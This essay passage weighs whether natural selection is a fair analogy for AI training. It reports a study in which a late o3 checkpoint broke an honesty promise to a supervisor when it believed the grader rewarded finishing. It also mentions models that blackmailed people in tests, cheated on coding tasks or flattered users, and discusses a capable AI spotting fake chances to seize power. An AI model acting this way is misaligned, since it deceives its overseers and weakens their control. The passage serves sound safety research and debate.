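Researchers can now test this difference in language models by checking whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects to score well. Meinke calls the second behavior reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. The spinning boat hacked its reward, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is still seeking reward, even though it hasn't hacked it.

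A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. For each false belief, they generated roughly 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained the model on them. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. Teaching only the grader's preference had not worked, because models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

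The team applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. In one test the model had to break a promise of honesty to a supervisor to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents had not made it dishonest. It largely stopped breaking promises when it believed that honesty would score better.

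The team also looked at harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding tests. The models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, while their responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

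The promise experiment is most relevant to the case of a person who knows why the taste for sweetness evolved and chooses the sweetener anyway. The late checkpoint still did what it predicted the grader would reward, even though it had information about what the developers wanted and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict between the two.

The late checkpoint differs from a person with a sweet tooth in an important way, however: it changed its behaviour along with its beliefs about the grader, whereas people would not start enjoying bitter food on hearing that natural selection now favoured it. If the base objective is the reward, a model that wants reward for its own sake comes close to inner alignment, like a person who wants descendants and eats accordingly. The failure is then a mismatch between the reward and the developers' intentions. A similar mismatch occurs when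 a person learns to want exactly what the reward circuitry reinforces. But the model may instead have been pleasing the grader to protect some other goal, and the experiment cannot distinguish these motives.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

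### Which traits spread in training

Other recent work asks why training makes some traits more common, which bears on the reading in which natural selection produced an imperfect reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit a trait exactly, the equation is:

```
change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w
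```

Here z is an individual's value for the trait and w is its number of offspring. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The trait then becomes more common, whether or not it is the reason they have more offspring.

The researchers first tested the idea on a simple learner that chose from a fixed set of actions. Its reward depended on a hidden measure of quality. They gave the actions a second trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. The trait could not spread if none of the actions had it. The liking for sweetness had a stronger advantage than this trait because it helped foragers find energy.

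Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team checked it on several training set-ups. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate in the model even if it is very rare at the start.

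In CoinRun, varying the coin's position made the agent less likely to pursue the wrong goal, because running right stopped earning points. But reward-seeking keeps earning points wherever the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, so adding environments does not select against it. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that broadening the training data, the standard remedy, would get rid of reward-seeking.

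## Whether evolution is a fair comparison for AI training

The food example is evidence about AI only if natural selection resembles the training of a neural network in the ways that matter. The argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for genetic fitness, and they came out wanting other things.
2. A modern person eating ice cream is a trained system meeting inputs that were absent from its training.
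3. AI developers are in the position of natural selection: they can reward behaviour, but they can't choose what the trained system comes to want.

If all three hold, developers should expect an AI to have a goal other than the one they trained it for. Critics have attacked all three.

### Did selection optimize people for fitness?

The writer Kaj Sotala rejects the first premise as it stands. Selection acts on traits, Sotala argues, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. In Sotala's example, someone breeds moths for a light colour, which depends on a gene with a light and a dark version. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each light copy of the gene then leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark copy leaves 32.5. It would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness, because the breeder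 wanted light moths and the two averages only measure how much the breeding favoured them.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. England's peppered moths became darker when pollution blackened the cities and lighter again when it cleared. A developer training an image classifier, by contrast, rewards the same thing throughout. Sotala also thinks that people still want most of what selection made their ancestors want, including children. In a 2022 poll, 78% of people had children or wanted them. Foragers have long practised infanticide, so contraception did not suddenly break the link between sex and family size. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. On this view, a person who enjoys ice cream is behaving as selection shaped her to, and an AI trained towards one constant goal might keep to it better than people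 keep to fitness.

One commenter replied that selection does not pick traits at random. Moths darkened because dark moths survived, so the target is better described as survival and reproduction than as any particular colour. The German cockroaches that came to avoid glucose fit this description, since liking glucose first helped cockroaches survive and avoiding it later did. A second commenter doubted that a constant goal would help, since selection still can't favour the intended goal over a simpler one that produces the same behaviour.

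Sotala then separated two claims. He accepts the weaker one, that a drive can keep operating after its consequences have changed, so training an AI to pursue a goal in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will do so in another. The stronger claim is that human history shows an AI could depart from its goal beyond recognition. Sotala sees no support for this, since an ancient Greek could still follow the motives of people today. The first commenter thought the weaker claim was enough, because abstract drives such as curiosity can produce completely new behaviour when circumstances change. The first premise still holds after Sotala's objection if it is reworded to say that selection favoured whatever spread genes and that people want things that used to have that effect, but the comparison no longer gives any estimate of how large the gap between the two should be.

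Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, disputes that there is a gap worth worrying about. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape. Cannell argues that if intelligence commonly led species away from genetic fitness, the historical record should contain clever animals that died out soon after they became clever, and that it contains none.

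A critic answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals in the same population, so total human population is the wrong measure. Population size is also weak evidence of people's motives. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue on the dispute, sets Cannell's claim against Soares's point that people would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation of fitness. Soares has also asked whether anyone would agree to be killed and replaced by a machine that used the same atoms to spread their genes, an offer that someone who truly wanted fitness would welcome.

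Cannell is measuring results while Soares is describing wants, so both can be right. Results matter more to anyone who has to live alongside an AI, which makes Cannell's point a serious one. But it depends on power being spread across a population. With many AIs, each slightly inclined towards human interests, Cannell expects their other aims to cancel out. Cannell concedes that if a single AI suddenly took over, the better comparison would be one medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. Cannell gave such a world a 50% to 90% chance of still doing reasonably well by the standard of fitness, and called the remaining risk high.

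Sucralose is poor evidence that a mismatch between what people want and what selection favoured ends badly. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that someone who ate only the tastiest foods would now have a harder time finding a mate and having children. If that is right, a sweetener that replaces sugar should bring people closer to what selection favoured. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* makes this complaint, saying that nobody is starving because they are too busy eating Splenda and comparing sucralose to a patch.

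### Is a modern person a trained system in a new setting?

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) disputes the second premise by tracing how someone comes to like ice cream. Natural selection gave people reward circuitry that responds to sugar, fat and salt, so a child who eats ice cream learns to seek out more of it. Companies can profit from foods that have this effect, so they make them as reinforcing as they can.

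Selection changed only the genome, which Pope compares to an AI's training code because it fixes how a network is built and how it learns. The connections in a person's brain, which form during that person's life, correspond to the network's settings. Genes do not carry what parents have learned, so every child starts again. The change from the savannah to the supermarket is therefore a case of two separate training runs with the same code and different data, rather than one trained system meeting new inputs. The different results are unsurprising, since each group of learners went after the food it was rewarded for, whether gazelle or ice cream.

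Pope thinks this confusion makes people too pessimistic, because two differently trained systems usually differ more than one system does between two settings. Since early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, he compares using selection to make them pursue it to landing a plane at a particular airport by adjusting the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. Training, by contrast, acts directly on the thinking of an AI that will presumably have a concept of human values. Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He doesn't claim this is easy, since many systems learn from reward functions whose details their makers don't know.

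A critic in the comments replied that both processes count as training. Selection over many lifetimes resembles the long training of a language model, and a single lifetime resembles what the finished model does with the material it meets in use. The two mappings are:

| In humans | Pope's counterpart in AI | The critic's counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shapes the genome | Programmers write the training code | Training adjusts the network's settings |
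| A person learns over a lifetime | Training adjusts the network's settings | The finished model responds to new material |

Each mapping fits part of the food example. People learn to want ice cream in particular, as Pope says. But the reward circuitry that makes the first spoonful pleasant was complete, or nearly complete, before the person ever tasted ice cream. The second premise is therefore true of the inborn liking for sweetness but false of the habits people build on it.

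The same critic's stronger objection was that Pope's advice to avoid rewarding bad actions amounts to telling developers to use the correct reward, which assumes they have already solved the problem. For everything people ate on the savannah, a reward for nutritious food would have looked the same as a reward for anything sweet and fatty. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace language models' habit of flattering people to a similar ambiguity, because the training data doesn't clearly distinguish helping users from pleasing them.

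Another commenter accepted Pope's mapping and revised the argument to fit it. In this version, a designer creating people on the savannah 100,000 years ago wants them to have many descendants. She puts a sugar detector on the tongue, connects it to a reward that hunger can adjust, tests the result and leaves. Each decision is sensible, but people later invent ice cream and cola, and some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. The designer corresponds to AI programmers, and lifetime learning corresponds to AI training, as Pope proposes. The argument no longer needs the second premise, but it assumes that the designer leaves, whereas AI developers may stay and correct their mistakes for as long as the AI lets them.

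Pope and Yudkowsky also agree more than the exchange suggests. Pope believes that training a network on an objective almost never makes it want to maximise that objective. He thinks language models, for example, predict text without wanting to. He therefore accepts that a trained system's wants can differ from the training criterion, as people's do according to the first premise. But he thinks the result need not be mysterious, because anyone who knows what a learner was rewarded for can make a good guess at what it will seek.

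### Are developers in the position of natural selection?

The third premise, which Yudkowsky and Soares state explicitly in their supplement, is that AI developers play the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, thought the comparison was good enough to give a beginner the gist of AI training but misleading about how hard alignment is. Natural selection has no foresight and did nothing to prepare people for conditions that had not yet arisen, whereas developers try to prepare an AI for such conditions. MacAskill adds that developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out its worst behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout training, while natural selection could only pick among random genomes. Interpretability tools let them see some of what happens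 inside the AI. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection strongly rewards.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that selection can influence motives only coarsely, because a genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and nothing of what the animal learns. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every parameter of the network. They consider it closer to human learning, where results are often predictable. For example, a child who grows up among people who all condemn lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

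Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the programme, it might not break down until it had produced people with abilities far beyond those of any human today. Christiano allows that it could break down eventually, so his comparison delays the point at which Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion would apply more than it refutes that conclusion.

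A MIRI employee, speaking personally, responded with the example of the tiger, whose coat is bright orange because its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection never acted on the difference. The employee argued that breeders likewise control only the traits they watch, which is how they ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe. Breeders also start with an animal that is already a dog, whereas an AI could vary in many more ways that nobody is checking. A critic of this reply, who also considers AI extremely dangerous, objected that neural networks do not vary so freely. They tend to learn simple patterns that fit their data, and developers can specify billions of examples. Training produces fluent language models, the critic argued, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak English. The critic thought the real difficulty was that nobody knows which data would lead to the right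 values, and the MIRI employee agreed that nobody knows this.

Neither the breeding comparison nor MacAskill's list fully addresses changes in what the AI is able to do. Another MIRI writer granted that developers have many tools that selection lacked, but doubted that these would be enough in a race to build superintelligence. The writer imagined a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day and feels safe because the army grows slowly. Testing the general's loyalty while a coup is impossible gives the ruler little evidence of what he will do once he could succeed. Developers can't easily stage a convincing opportunity for an AI to seize power either, because a capable AI may notice that it is fake.

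Jeremy Gillen thinks MacAskill was answering an argument the book doesn't make. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, along with several examples from AI, only to argue that the link between a training environment and the preferences it produces is complicated and poorly understood. That alone would mean fools shouldn't attempt alignment, but not that it is hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some of the complications are hard to spot, that some are hard to patch, and that certain flaws will show up only after an AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning, has reflected on itself and changed, or has built new AIs. They need all of these claims to conclude that nobody could realistically remove every flaw with anything like today's understanding.

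On this reading, MacAskill's points still count, but against the added premises. Testing and interpretability help spot flaws, while detailed shaping and training against power-seeking help patch them. Gillen replies that the strange behaviour of existing models shows that current methods do neither well. But Gillen also says that the chapter gives only brief examples of flaws that are hard to spot and no support for the claim that they are hard to patch. Human evolution can't provide that support, because nobody was trying to patch any flaws.

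One commenter told Gillen that very few readers would take the book so narrowly. Yudkowsky and Soares don't distinguish carefully between a single training run and the whole process in which developers inspect a model, adjust the training and try again. If the analogy covers only a single run, they needed to explain how it applies to the whole process, which is what companies use. Gillen didn't recall such an explanation either, but thought a general reader could work it out from the book's claims that flaws are hard to see and that patches often fail in new situations.

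The objections to the third premise don't affect the first two. They are also compatible with a narrower version of the third, that developers, like natural selection, reward behaviour without knowing exactly what desires they are creating. The objections show only that developers need not therefore do as badly as natural selection did.

### Does the argument prove too much?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) grants the book's premises for the sake of argument and applies them to human descendants. He summarises the book as holding that knowing how a mind was selected or trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. But human descendants will also change through selection and training, including cultural training. If nobody can predict what they will want, and they will be far more powerful than anyone who hasn't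 changed, the same reasoning implies that they are deadly too. Hanson takes this as a reason to doubt the reasoning, particularly the claims that nothing can be predicted from past training and that people can influence their successors only at the start.

Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it could change faster, or because human desires are less pliable. He answered that culture also changes values quickly and makes people very pliable. A commenter argued that deliberate changes differ from random ones. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to an engine's design almost certainly won't improve it, but knowledgeable changes can. In the same way, the commenter said, people who value happiness can deliberately create successors who value it.

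This reply works for parents and teachers who understand what they are passing on. It works less well for cultural drift, which nobody designs, and Hanson could fairly ask why drift should alarm people less. It also brings back the third premise, because MacAskill and Gillen disagree about whether AI development is more like engineering or like banging iron together.

Barnett and colleagues founded the AI company Mechanize, and say that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They object to the reliance on analogy. The chapter on why AIs won't want what their makers intended contains about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company, but by their count almost no research on real models. Yudkowsky and Soares do list real cases in their online material, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered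 users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are very human behaviours and so poor evidence of alien desires. They also complain that the theory fits any observation, because a well-behaved AI might always be pretending. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* similarly asks why anyone would expect to judge the problem without studying how AI works in detail.

Commenters defended the book by arguing that some dangers may not appear until systems are much more capable, so a sound argument can be worth heeding before there are cases to observe. They also argued that an AI wouldn't need alien desires to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman abilities would be dangerous enough. The second defence is good, but it gives up the claim that the ice cream example was supposed to support, that we should expect AIs to want strange and unforeseeable things.

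In its reply to MacAskill, MIRI also makes a version of the argument that doesn't rely on evolution. It claims that training for success tends to produce minds with many competing drives, that existing models show signs of such drives, and that developers' fixes suppress the symptoms without reaching the causes. Researchers can test each of these claims on real systems. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 was a test of this general kind, and the drive it detected was a growing readiness to do whatever the grader would reward. Pope's account of ice cream also implies much the same result, though that account is not very reassuring when the grader rewards the wrong behaviour.
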